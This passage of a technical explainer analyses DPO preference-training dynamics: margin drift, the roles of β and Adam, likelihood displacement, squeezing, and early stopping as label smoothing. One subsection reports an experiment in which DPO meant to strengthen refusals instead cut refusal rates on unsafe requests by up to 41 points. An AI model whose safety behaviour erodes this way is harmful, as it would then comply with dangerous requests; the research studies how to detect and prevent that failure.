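| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.00010 |

In the later stage, each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3 to the margin and divides the loss by ten. The drift never stops, but doubling the margin from 6.9 to 13.8 takes a thousand times as much training.

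*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) derives the same equation and a corresponding one for IPO. Under IPO's squared loss, the gap converges exponentially to its target of 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at β = 0.1. Neither equation shows where the probability mass goes.

### β as speed and scale

β enters the equation twice. It sets the speed, through the β² in c, and it converts the margin into a gap, since Δ = m/β. The table shows the gap in nats for different amounts of training, measured by ηg²t.

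| β | ηg²t = 10 | ηg²t = 1,000 | ηg²t = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 4.9 | 218 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 22 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 11 | 20 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 6.9 | 12 |

A small β keeps the policy close to the reference model in a short run, because training has barely begun, but lets it go much further in a long run. For any given amount of training, the gap is widest when β is about 2.9/√(ηg²t), which is 0.09 at ηg²t = 1,000. At that β, the margin ends at exactly 2.

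*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) measured this effect in a language model. The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons, for six epochs with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The learning rate schedule was the same for every β from 0.0005 to 0.3. At the first logged step, the gradient was proportional to β to within about 2%, as the derivation predicts.

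The policy moved furthest from the reference model at an intermediate β. The table gives the reverse KL divergence per token and the average gap on held-out pairs. The last column gives the result of the one-pair equation, using the run's initial gradient length (about 250) and the sum of its step sizes (0.91).

| β | Reverse KL per token | Measured gap | Gap from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
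| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 14 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 68 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 162 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 112 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 28 |

The equation is accurate at the two smallest values of β, where the margin stays close to zero. It also predicts that the margin rises and then falls as β increases, but puts the peak at β = 0.012, while the measured peak lies between 0.0025 and 0.003. Its predictions are too low near the measured peak, probably because the gradient of the gap lengthens as the policy moves, and two to four times too high at larger β. The equation treats all pairs as a single pair, while the held-out average includes pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

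Kruzhilov explains the peak with a stopping tolerance τ. Training on a pair effectively ends when the gradient βσ(−m) falls below τ, which happens at a gap of log(β/τ − 1)/β. If β is below 2τ, the gradient is under the tolerance from the start and the policy hardly moves. The gap is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ and shrinks as β increases further. With τ at about 0.0006, this curve matches the measured shape well, but τ was fitted to the same sweep, so the formula did not predict the peak's location.

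The loss does not measure how far a run has drifted, because it depends only on the product of β and the gap. Kruzhilov trained two sets of models on UltraFeedback, one with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, the other with β doubled and the learning rate halved. After six epochs their validation losses were 0.521 and 0.522, but their reverse KL divergences were 0.81 and 0.28 per token. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of a fixed reference system, the first set won 49% of length-adjusted comparisons and the second set won 62%. The losses matched less closely in a similar test on HH-RLHF, where they differed by up to 0.03.

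As a remedy, Kruzhilov proposes subtracting log 2 from the DPO loss and dividing the result by β. In the one-pair equation, c then becomes βηg². The gap's initial speed no longer depends on β, and for a given amount of training a larger β always gives a smaller gap. This separates the two roles but does not create a finite optimum. With one-sided labels, the new loss falls towards −0.69/β, and in the limiting case β = 0 it becomes −Δ/2, which has no lower bound. Runs at β = 0 were less stable than the others. Kruzhilov doesn't claim that the change produces better models, and a comparison with DPO over eight seeds, with matched learning rates, found no significant difference.

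A developer who compares values of β with SGD should therefore adjust the learning rate too, or the comparison will mix a change in the objective with a change in the length of the run. When IPO's loss is (Δ − 1/(2β))², a smaller β makes training faster instead, because the first gradient is proportional to 1/β.

### Many pairs and the maximum-margin direction

With N pairs, each pair's gap also responds to training on the others. If vᵢ is the gradient of pair i's gap, then pair j's gap grows at the rate

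dΔⱼ/dt = (ηβ/N) · Σᵢ σ(−mᵢ) (vᵢ·vⱼ)

If the gradients of N pairs are all at right angles to each other, each pair follows the one-pair equation N times more slowly. For 10,000 pairs, that lowers each margin by about 9.2 late in training. If the gradients are all identical, training on any pair raises every pair's margin equally, so there is no slowdown.

The weights σ(−mᵢ) also change the direction of training. Consider a model with two parameters, both starting at zero, where pair 1's margin is three times the first parameter and pair 2's margin equals the second. At the start, gradient descent changes the parameters in a ratio of 3 to 1, because pair 1 has the larger gradient. As pair 1's margin grows, its weight falls and pair 2's gradient becomes larger. With c set to pair 2's constant, the ratio of the first parameter to the second is 1 to 2.0 at ct = 100, 1 to 2.4 at 10,000 and 1 to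 2.6 at a million.

The limiting direction is 1 to 3, which makes the smaller of the two margins as large as possible for a parameter change of a given length. This is the maximum-margin direction in Soudry and colleagues' theorem. Convergence in this example is so slow that a run that stops after a realistic time can still be far from that direction.

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, extend the theorem to DPO. They replace the network with its linear approximation at the start of training (the neural tangent kernel regime). Each margin is then the dot product of the parameter change and a fixed feature vector, and the DPO loss becomes logistic regression. If training follows gradient flow and some parameter change ranks every pair correctly, the direction of the parameter change converges to the maximum-margin direction. This limiting direction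 depends only on the support pairs, which are a subset of the pairs tied for the smallest margin.

The total parameter change is a weighted sum of the feature vectors, in which each pair's coefficient is its weight σ(−m) summed over training. Sasaki and Sato tracked these coefficients on 1,000 pairs and measured the share held by the top 10% of pairs, which would be 10% if all coefficients were equal.

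| Model | After 1 epoch | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10.9% | 39.6% (1,000 epochs) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 11.0% | 43.7% (1,000 epochs) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.8% | 52.5% (3 epochs) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 11.2% | 43.8% (3 epochs) |

In a smaller test with 100 pairs, a bound from the same theory allowed at most 14 support pairs for GPT-2 Small and 11 for GPT-2 Medium.

The coefficients concentrate, and in the larger models they do so within an ordinary number of epochs, but this doesn't show that the direction converges. Even after 1,000 epochs, the other 90% of pairs accounted for more than half of the total in both GPT-2 models.

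The theorem also relies on two conditions that conflict in practice. Its limit requires endless training, but the linear approximation is reliable only while the parameters stay near their starting values, and endless training on separable data moves them arbitrarily far away. The result is more useful for predicting which pairs most affect a run's direction once the easy pairs have large margins. The remaining hard pairs are likely to include mislabelled ones, so labelling errors may increasingly influence a long run on noisy data.

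### What Adam changes

Adam and AdamW divide a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, plus a tiny constant ε. A fixed factor such as β scales both the average and the estimate, so it cancels. Kruzhilov calculates that this cancellation fails only when β is near or below a threshold, which was about 0.00001 for a Mamba-2 model and 0.0000007 for Qwen3-4B at the start of training. At the usual values of 0.01 to 0.2, β therefore has almost no effect on the initial speed under Adam, but it still determines the gap at which the weight σ(−m) starts to fall.

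Adam can also remove the slowdown that makes the drift logarithmic. If the gradient keeps its direction and shrinks slowly, each parameter still moves by about the learning rate η per step, so the gap grows at a constant rate. With the gradients measured in the HelpSteer3 experiment, Adam with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ could widen the average gap by as much as about 0.5 nats per step.

A rapidly shrinking gradient lowers that speed because Adam's estimate of the gradient's typical size lags behind. At the common decay setting of 0.999, the estimate can fall by at most 0.05% per step, which limits the long-run growth of a single pair's margin to about 0.0005 per step. The margin still grows linearly, whereas under gradient flow its late growth rate is about 1/t, which is lower than 0.0005 after step 2,000.

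The choice of optimizer also affects the direction. Suppose there is one pair, and its gap rises twice as fast with the first parameter as with the second. Gradient descent changes the two parameters in a ratio of 2 to 1, while Adam changes them almost equally. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam approaches the direction that maximizes the smallest margin under a limit on the largest change to any one parameter, instead of a limit on the overall length of the change. The proof covers linear classifiers trained on the full dataset at every step. If the learning rate decays slowly enough, Adam approaches this direction in polynomial time.

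The DPO theorem assumes gradient flow. Sasaki and Sato found that more than 90% of the entries in a DPO feature vector are near zero, because the gradients from tokens that the two responses share largely cancel. They argue that this concentrates the update in few parameters. Their argument does not carry over directly to Adam, which takes nearly full-size steps even for parameters whose gradients are small, as long as those gradients are consistent.

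Adam's bias also depends on the batches and on ε. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, using one example per step, converges to the same direction as gradient descent. On separable data the gradients eventually fall below any fixed ε, and Adam's steps then become proportional to the gradient. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) therefore keeps ε fixed and analyses both kinds of margin. The gradients from the HelpSteer3 experiment suggest that, at β = 0.1 and the default ε, Adam's steps would become proportional to the gradient at a margin of roughly 12, or a gap of 120 nats. A typical run probably spends most of its time before that point, when Adam and gradient descent differ most.

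### Gaps measured with AdamW

Xu and colleagues tested the one-pair theory on seven models from five families, using LoRA, AdamW and β = 0.1. Within 3,000 steps the DPO gap reached between 204 and 1,540 nats, while the IPO gap ended between 0.5 and 7.2, around its target of 5. Four DPO runs that differed only in their random seed drifted at very different speeds, with gaps of 152, 348, 785 and 2,219 nats after 1,000 steps.

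The one-pair equation can't produce gaps this large with realistic constants. A gap of 1,540 nats at β = 0.1 is a margin of 154, which would require ct to be about 10⁶⁷. To reconcile theory with experiment, Xu and colleagues fit an effective β, which is β/4.4 for their smaller maths dataset. Even with that value, ct would have to be about 10¹⁵. The experiments support the prediction that DPO's gap keeps growing while IPO's stays bounded, but not the prediction that the growth is logarithmic.

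Direct fits don't settle the question either. With six measurements per run, a logarithmic curve fitted better than a straight line when there were 4 or 16 responses per prompt, but worse when there were 8.

The study treats Adam as a positive factor that speeds up or slows down the one-pair equation. Such a factor can't move a point where the drift is zero, so IPO's target doesn't change. But the factor can grow as the gradient shrinks, which turns the margin's logarithmic growth into linear growth. It can also shrink so fast that the margin stops at a finite value. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the rate can change, but their claim that the margin always keeps growing without bound holds only if the positive factor doesn't shrink too fast.

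They also predict that randomly reversed labels stop the drift. Reversing 10% of the labels reduced the final gap from 1,041 to 97 nats, which matches their formula with the fitted β. The formula averages over the reversals as if every pair had votes on both sides, but when each pair has only one label, a flexible model can fit the reversed labels too. These runs lasted at most 2,000 steps, so the plateau may be temporary.

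### Learning rates, gradients and interference

Training schedules usually lower the learning rate towards zero, so the sum of the step sizes replaces ηt in the one-pair equation. A cosine schedule, which follows a smooth curve to zero, roughly halves that sum compared with a constant rate at the peak value. Late in training, this reduces the margin by only log 2, or about 0.7. If the rate fell as 1/t, the margin would still grow without limit, though extremely slowly, but if it fell as 1/t², the sum would be finite and the margin would level off. Any run stops moving when its learning rate reaches zero, so a plateau at the end of a schedule is not evidence of an optimum.

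The gradient of the gap also changes during training. In the HelpSteer3 experiment, its estimated length rose from about 250 to between 360 and 370 during the first epoch. Because the equation contains the square of this length, the increase has about the same effect as doubling the learning rate. The growth was stronger on HH-RLHF. Kruzhilov warns that these lengths don't describe a typical pair, because they come from the average gradient of a batch, in which the gradients of different pairs partly cancel.

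Interference can reverse the drift of a single pair. If vᵢ·vⱼ is negative, training on pair i narrows the gap of pair j, and if pair j is easy, its own training term has little weight to offset this. The average gap can therefore keep growing while many individual gaps shrink. Xu and colleagues counted how many of 50 hard maths pairs rose above a gap of 100 nats and later fell back below it. With ordinary DPO, 4 did. When the rejected response's term had 75% of its normal weight, 42 did, although the average gap at the end was still 304 nats.

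An exact forecast would need the dot products between the pairs' gradients throughout the run. Recording the gap for each pair in a small fixed sample takes much less compute and measures the drift directly.

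## Recognising the drift in training curves and outputs

A falling loss and a growing margin do not show whether a policy is improving or only approaching the boundary. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports a DPO run that trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on human comparisons published by Anthropic. The log-ratio gap grew by 14.45 nats, so the loss fell as intended. But the log-probability of preferred responses fell by 11.90 nats on average, and that of rejected responses fell by 26.35. A fall of 11.90 nats makes a response about 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of unrelated responses fell by 27.55 nats, while that of the sequence of the model's most likely token at each position rose by 5.85.

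This is likelihood displacement, and it is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report DPO pushing both probabilities towards zero, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls it a critical issue.

### What to log

Most of the useful measurements need only a fixed set of a few hundred comparisons, some from the training data and some held out. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) recorded the log-probabilities of responses to 500 prompts every 25 updates. For each prompt, they also tracked paraphrases of both responses, answers to other prompts and random strings of words.

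| Quantity | Sign of a run heading for the boundary | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of preferred responses | Falls below its starting value | Equally good answers may have gained |
| Log-probability of rejected responses | Keeps falling long after the pairs are ranked correctly | Some fall is the purpose of training |
| Margin | Grows without levelling off | Very different policies can have the same margin |
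| Training accuracy | Reaches 100% while the loss keeps falling | It measures change from the reference model, not what the policy would write |
| KL divergence from the reference model | Keeps rising | An average can hide a few extreme prompts |
| Log-probability of the most likely tokens | Climbs towards 0 | Ordinary fine-tuning raises it too |
| Log-probability of unrelated responses | Falls by as much as that of the rejected ones | Nonsense should become less likely |
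| Response length | Drifts steadily or hits the limit | The preferred responses may simply be longer |
| Samples | Repetition, or answers opposite to the preferred ones | A small sample misses rare failures |

Training accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected responses log-probabilities of −50 and −40, and the policy gives them −52 and −45. The margin is (−2) − (−5) = 3 nats, so the pair counts as correct, even though the policy is about 1,100 times more likely to write the rejected response. Once accuracy reaches 100%, any further fall in the loss comes only from wider margins.

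Responses sampled from the policy can be used to estimate the reverse KL divergence, and responses sampled from the reference model can be used to estimate the forward divergence. Either estimate adds information that the loss lacks, as Kruzhilov's two sets of models with almost equal losses showed.

Growing response length is weaker evidence of drift. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes it to the data, because DPO favours longer answers if the preferred responses are systematically longer. A developer can check this by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses in the dataset. A sudden jump to the length limit, like the one that ruined the Clip-Cov run in reinforcement learning, is much more alarming.

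In reinforcement learning, entropy plays a similar role to the margin and has a similar weakness. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) points out that entropy averages over the whole vocabulary and so misses shifts among the most likely tokens. If two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% swap probabilities, the entropy does not change. The paper recommends tracking the probabilities of the top few candidates directly.

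### Why both probabilities can fall while the margin grows

The change in the two log-probabilities has two parts. Let Δ be the log-ratio gap and s the average of the two changes, a shift common to both responses. Then

change for the preferred response = s + Δ/2

change for the rejected response = s − Δ/2

Let Δ be the change in the preferred response's log-probability since the start of training minus the change in the rejected response's, and let s be the mean of the two changes. The DPO loss depends on Δ but not on s, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. The preferred response's log-probability changes by s + Δ/2, so it drops whenever s is below −Δ/2, which is called displacement. In the Pythia run, s was −19.1 and Δ/2 was 7.2, so the preferred response's log-probability fell by 11.9. Plotting s alongside Δ makes displacement easy to see during training.

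*Gradient-Gated DPO* compares several losses on the same model and data. DPO-Shift reduces the weight of the rejected response on a schedule, Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets, and Gate-DPO weakens the gradient on a rejected response that is already unlikely. All changes are in nats.

| Method | Gap | Preferred | Rejected | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
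| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.41 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |

IPO and this version of Gate-DPO reached the same gap, but unrelated responses lost more than five times as much under IPO. A developer who ranked these methods by margin would put DPO-Shift and DPO first.

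Nothing in the loss itself pushes s down, so the common shift must have another cause. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and more than one could be acting at once.

### Similar responses

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trace displacement to the way a language model represents text. The model turns the preceding text into a vector called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. Training on a preference for one token over another therefore moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This also raises the logit of any other token whose unembedding points in that direction.

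A one-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. Let the unembeddings be +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never", and train the model to prefer "No" to "Never". The difference is −1 − (−2) = +1, so training raises the hidden embedding, which favours "Yes". If only the hidden embedding changes, and it rises by 2, the probabilities change as follows:

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
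| Yes | 10% | 86% |
| No (preferred) | 85% | 13% |
| Never (rejected) | 5% | 0.1% |

The log-probability gap between "No" and "Never" has grown by 2 nats, so the loss has fallen, but the model now usually gives the opposite answer.

Razin and colleagues observed the same reversal in real models, whose unembeddings have thousands of dimensions. Their prompts asked whether the model agrees with a statement and called for a one-token answer. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of tokens. The table gives the average probability of the preferred token before training and after its largest drop.

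| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mostly forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Forms of both "no" and "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

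Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In experiments with one-token answers, it tended to be catastrophic when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings. Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, large datasets, long responses or the initial fine-tuning. None of these is necessary, because displacement occurred with one prompt and one-token answers, and also in models that had skipped the fine-tuning.

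For longer responses, the theory adds a dependence on the hidden embeddings at every position. Let H(w) and H(l) be the sums of the hidden embeddings along the preferred and rejected responses. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = H(w) · H(l) − ‖H(w)‖²

and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The exact formula weights each pair of positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive and set them all to 1.

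To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and trained models separately on five sets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. In every model, the sets with higher scores showed more displacement. On the lowest-scoring set, the preferred responses became more likely. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the responses and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement. A developer can compute the score before training with one forward pass over the dataset.

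The score also depends on response length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive. If they were all equal, a pair with a 100-token preferred response and a 150-token rejected one would add 15,000 of these products to the score and subtract 10,000. Pairs with a longer rejected response therefore tend to score high, so Razin and colleagues use a length-normalised version when filtering data.

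In the bag-of-words model that Fisch and colleagues used to show probability moving to a repeated token, the preferred response also loses probability faster when the two responses are nearly the same. No single stopping point therefore suits a whole dataset, because by the time training has separated the very different pairs, it may already have damaged the similar ones.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

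Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and trained them to refuse more. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, each model generated two responses. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. The researchers trained the models with DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

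On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain these drops, because refusal was the only training goal.

More than 70% of the prompts had produced two refusals, so most of the training was like teaching the model to prefer "No" over "Never". Pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers tended to have the highest length-normalised CHES scores. Training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate.

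Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall, and so did adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusals dropped again when more were kept. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many different models caused no displacement.

These 2024 models are several generations old, but the experiment still shows why a team should measure the intended behaviour during training. The loss fell steadily throughout, and a margin curve would have looked healthy.

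### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland first consider training that pushes down a single token. A gradient step of size 1 against a token with probability p lowers its logit by 1 − p and raises each other token's logit by its own probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest increase. The table shows the effect of one such step on a peaked and a flat distribution.

| Token | Peaked: before | Peaked: after | Flat: before | Flat: after |
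|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.3% | 25% | 29.7% |
| B | 10% | 5.5% | 25% | 29.7% |
| C | 9% | 4.9% | 25% | 29.7% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% | 25% | 10.9% |

In the peaked case, A gained nine percentage points, almost all of them from B and C, because the rejected token had only one to lose. In the flat case, every token except the rejected one gained probability. Ren and Sutherland call the first pattern the squeezing effect and prove that it is strongest when the distribution is peaked and the rejected token is already unlikely.

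Squeezing alone does not explain why the preferred response loses probability. If both responses are single tokens with their own logits, DPO raises one logit and lowers the other by the same amount, so the preferred token always gains probability. But in longer responses, the rejected text soon reaches contexts that the preferred text does not share. There, DPO only pushes the rejected tokens down, which sharpens the distribution. The shared parameters can spread this sharpening to similar contexts in the preferred response.

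Ren and Sutherland tested the account on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 comparisons. During DPO, the preferred responses, the rejected responses and all the paraphrases became less likely, and the lost probability moved to the model's most likely tokens. Ren and Sutherland measured this by taking the most likely token at each position of the preferred response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, faster than supervised fine-tuning had raised that of the preferred responses (from −130 to −90).

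They also tried to weaken the effect by fine-tuning the model on both responses instead of only the preferred one, which made the rejected responses more likely before DPO began. With ChatGPT as judge, this model won 47% of comparisons with the ordinary pipeline before DPO, 69% after four epochs of DPO and 67% after six. With Claude as judge, it won 47%, 60% and 54%. *Gradient-Gated DPO* found a more limited benefit in 2026. With the extra fine-tuning, the log-probability of unrelated responses fell by 20.27 nats instead of 27.55, but that of the preferred responses still fell by 12.20.

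Two later papers refine the explanation. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that negative updates enlarge the model's prediction errors fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, attributes the squeezing effect to rejected responses that are already easy to tell apart from the chosen ones. DPO gives such pairs a small weight, but often not small enough to stop the negative updates. The paper therefore treats the effect as a failure to control these updates, not an inherent flaw of preference training.

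Squeezing and the bag-of-words mechanism can both produce repeated phrases in the samples, but the repetitions should differ. Squeezing strengthens whatever the model already favoured, while the bag-of-words model repeats the token that most distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one. The repeated words may therefore be a clue to the cause.

### Unequal gradients

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe three stages of DPO training: a drastic drop in the rejected response's probability, a degradation into merely suppressing rejected responses, and a dispersion of probability to responses outside the data. They explain these stages by comparing the slopes of the loss with respect to the two probabilities:

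slope for the rejected response / slope for the preferred response = −π(w)/π(l)

If the preferred response is ten times as likely as the rejected one, the slope for the rejected response is ten times as steep as the slope for the preferred one, and this ratio grows as training continues.

This comparison depends on whether the slopes are taken with respect to probabilities or log-probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, both slopes have the same size, βσ(−m), so *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* is wrong to restate the inequality for them. Training changes logits, and Yan and colleagues show in an appendix that the gradients on the logits of individual tokens are of similar scale for the two responses. A plot of the slope with respect to π(l) is therefore a poor warning signal, because the slope becomes very large whenever π(l) is tiny.

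There is a real asymmetry at the token level: a token's log-probability gets harder to raise as it rises and easier to lower as it falls. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the token's own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If a preferred and a rejected token both start at 90%, both slopes are 0.1. The preferred token's slope shrinks to 0.01 when its probability reaches 99%, while the rejected token's slope grows to 0.9 when its probability drops to 10%.

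Yan and colleagues illustrate the three stages with a small network that chooses among ten responses to each of four prompts. Four responses appear as preferred, four as rejected and two in no comparison. At first the preferred responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. Later the preferred responses declined too, and the two unseen responses gained. The decline was mildest when the preferred and rejected responses both started out likely, and in that case the best response peaked at a probability of about 0.6.

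They then trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on mathematics, using responses from different sources. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the table shows the share of answers that received full marks, averaged over two test sets.

| Preferred responses | Rejected responses | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 37.1% | 47.5% |
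| Textbook-style solutions | Baichuan2-33B | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Textbook-style solutions | Qwen | 26.8% | 46.6% |

When both the chosen and rejected responses came from the Baichuan2 model itself, scores were best and the probability of the rejected responses fell most slowly. The 13B results fit the theory well, but the 33B results fit it less well because the model improved even when both responses came from other sources.

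Ren and Sutherland also expect less squeezing when a model trains on its own responses, because those are already fairly likely. But the refusal experiment used the models' own responses and still failed badly. A model's responses to the same prompt can be very similar to each other, so training on them may reduce the displacement caused by squeezing but increase the displacement caused by similarity.

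### What the missing optimum contributes

The lack of a finite optimum lets the gap between the preferred and rejected responses keep growing, but it does not force the preferred response's log-probability down. If a preferred response starts at a log-probability of −130, it can gain at most 130 nats, so a gap of 1,540 nats, the largest that Xu and colleagues measured, would require the rejected response to lose at least 1,410 nats.

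Displacement can also begin long before the missing optimum matters. In the example with "No" and "Never", "No" starts losing probability at the first step. When it has dropped to 13%, the gap is only 2 nats, and the DPO loss with β = 0.1 has fallen only from 0.69 to 0.60. IPO has a finite optimum, but it would do even more damage here, because its target at β = 0.1 is a gap of 5 nats, where "No" has a probability of 0.04% and "Yes" has 99.96%. Razin and colleagues found similar displacement when they replaced DPO with IPO in their one-token experiments, and the CHES score predicted it there too.

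A finite optimum can still limit the harm. On Pythia-410M, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 11.90 nats under DPO and 0.95 under IPO. IPO's smaller gap explains only part of this difference, because the log-probability fell by 0.82 nats per nat of gap under DPO and 0.11 under IPO. Displacement may accelerate as the gap widens, or the two losses may weight the pairs differently during training. A comparison at the end of training cannot distinguish these explanations.

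When the preferred responses start to lose probability helps identify the cause. If they lose it from the first steps, the likely cause is the data, and pairs with similar responses are the first thing to check. If their probability rises and then falls, the run has probably gone on too long for its loss. The clearest example is the small network of Yan and colleagues, in which the preferred responses improved at first and declined only later.

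### When displacement is harmless

A preferred response is the better of two answers, but not necessarily a good one. If the policy learns to write something better than both, the preferred response should become less likely. Even when that response is good, its exact wording rarely matters. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability shifted to other spellings of the same word. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success in general instruction following that displacement is often benign there.

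Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on larger recent models in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*. They trained three models with DPO on UltraFeedback for one epoch. The table gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the average change, in percentage points, on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Win rate before DPO | Win rate after DPO | Change on the seven tests |
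|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 23.7% | −2.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8% | 21.7% | −3.25 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 4.5% | 9.0% | −1.58 |

Answers improved on this measure while the preferred responses became less likely. Im and colleagues explain this by looking at individual tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the log-probability of most tokens changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the token that fell most in a response typically lost about 10. If one token in a 400-token response loses 10 nats and each of the others gains 0.02, the response as a whole loses about 2 nats, even though 399 of its tokens have become more likely. Logging the largest token drop in each response along with the total change distinguishes this pattern from a general decline.

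Even a few outliers can do harm, however, because one token near the start of an answer can decide whether the model refuses a request or complies. A large change there can reverse the whole response. The lower scores on the seven tests also suggest that DPO did some harm. When Im and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the combined probability of the two responses near its starting value, and normalised the loss for length, the Llama model gained 3.04 points on those tests instead of losing 3.25, and its win rate rose to 25.0%.

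Keeping the preferred responses likely is not enough either. When Im and colleagues added a supervised term to DPO that directly raises the probability of these responses, the Llama model's win rate dropped to 4.1%, far below its starting value, while its average on the seven tests rose by 0.53 points. With the same term, Mistral's win rate was 20.1% and its average rose by 3.88 points.

Tracking the probability of paraphrases of the preferred response is a more direct check on where the probability went. If displacement only moves probability to other wordings of a good answer, the paraphrases should become more likely. In Ren and Sutherland's runs, they lost probability faster than the preferred response itself, so this harmless explanation does not fit those models. The check needs only a few hundred paraphrases, written once before training.

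## Deciding when to stop training

On a single pair, stopping a DPO run early has the same effect as label smoothing, which trains on each pair as if a small share ε of the votes had gone against the recorded label. With label smoothing, the best margin is log((1 − ε)/ε), which is finite. The one-pair equation, m + exp(m) = ct + 1, gives the margin after any amount of training, so each stopping time corresponds to a value of ε:

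ε = 1/(1 + exp(m)) = 1/(ct + 2 − m)

Late in training, ε is close to 1/(ct). At ct = 100 the margin is 4.57 and ε is about 1%. A team that stops there gets about the same margin as it would with 1% label smoothing, even if it didn't intend to regularise.

### Unequal regularisation across pairs

Label smoothing sets the same ε for every pair, but a stopping time does not, because the constant c differs from pair to pair. It is proportional to g², where g is the length of the gradient of the log-ratio gap. The table shows four pairs in a run that stops when a typical pair reaches ct = 100.

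| g² relative to a typical pair | ct | Margin | Equivalent ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 25 | 3.13 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 100 | 4.57 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 400 | 5.98 | 0.25% |
| 16 | 1,600 | 7.37 | 0.06% |

The gradient length is not directly connected to how reliable a label is. Longer responses probably tend to have longer gradients, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Suppose 90% of people agree with every label in a dataset, and training stops when the typical pair reaches a margin of 2.2, which corresponds to 90% agreement. At that point, a pair with four times the squared gradient length has a margin that implies 97% agreement, and a pair with a quarter of the squared length has a margin that implies 72%.

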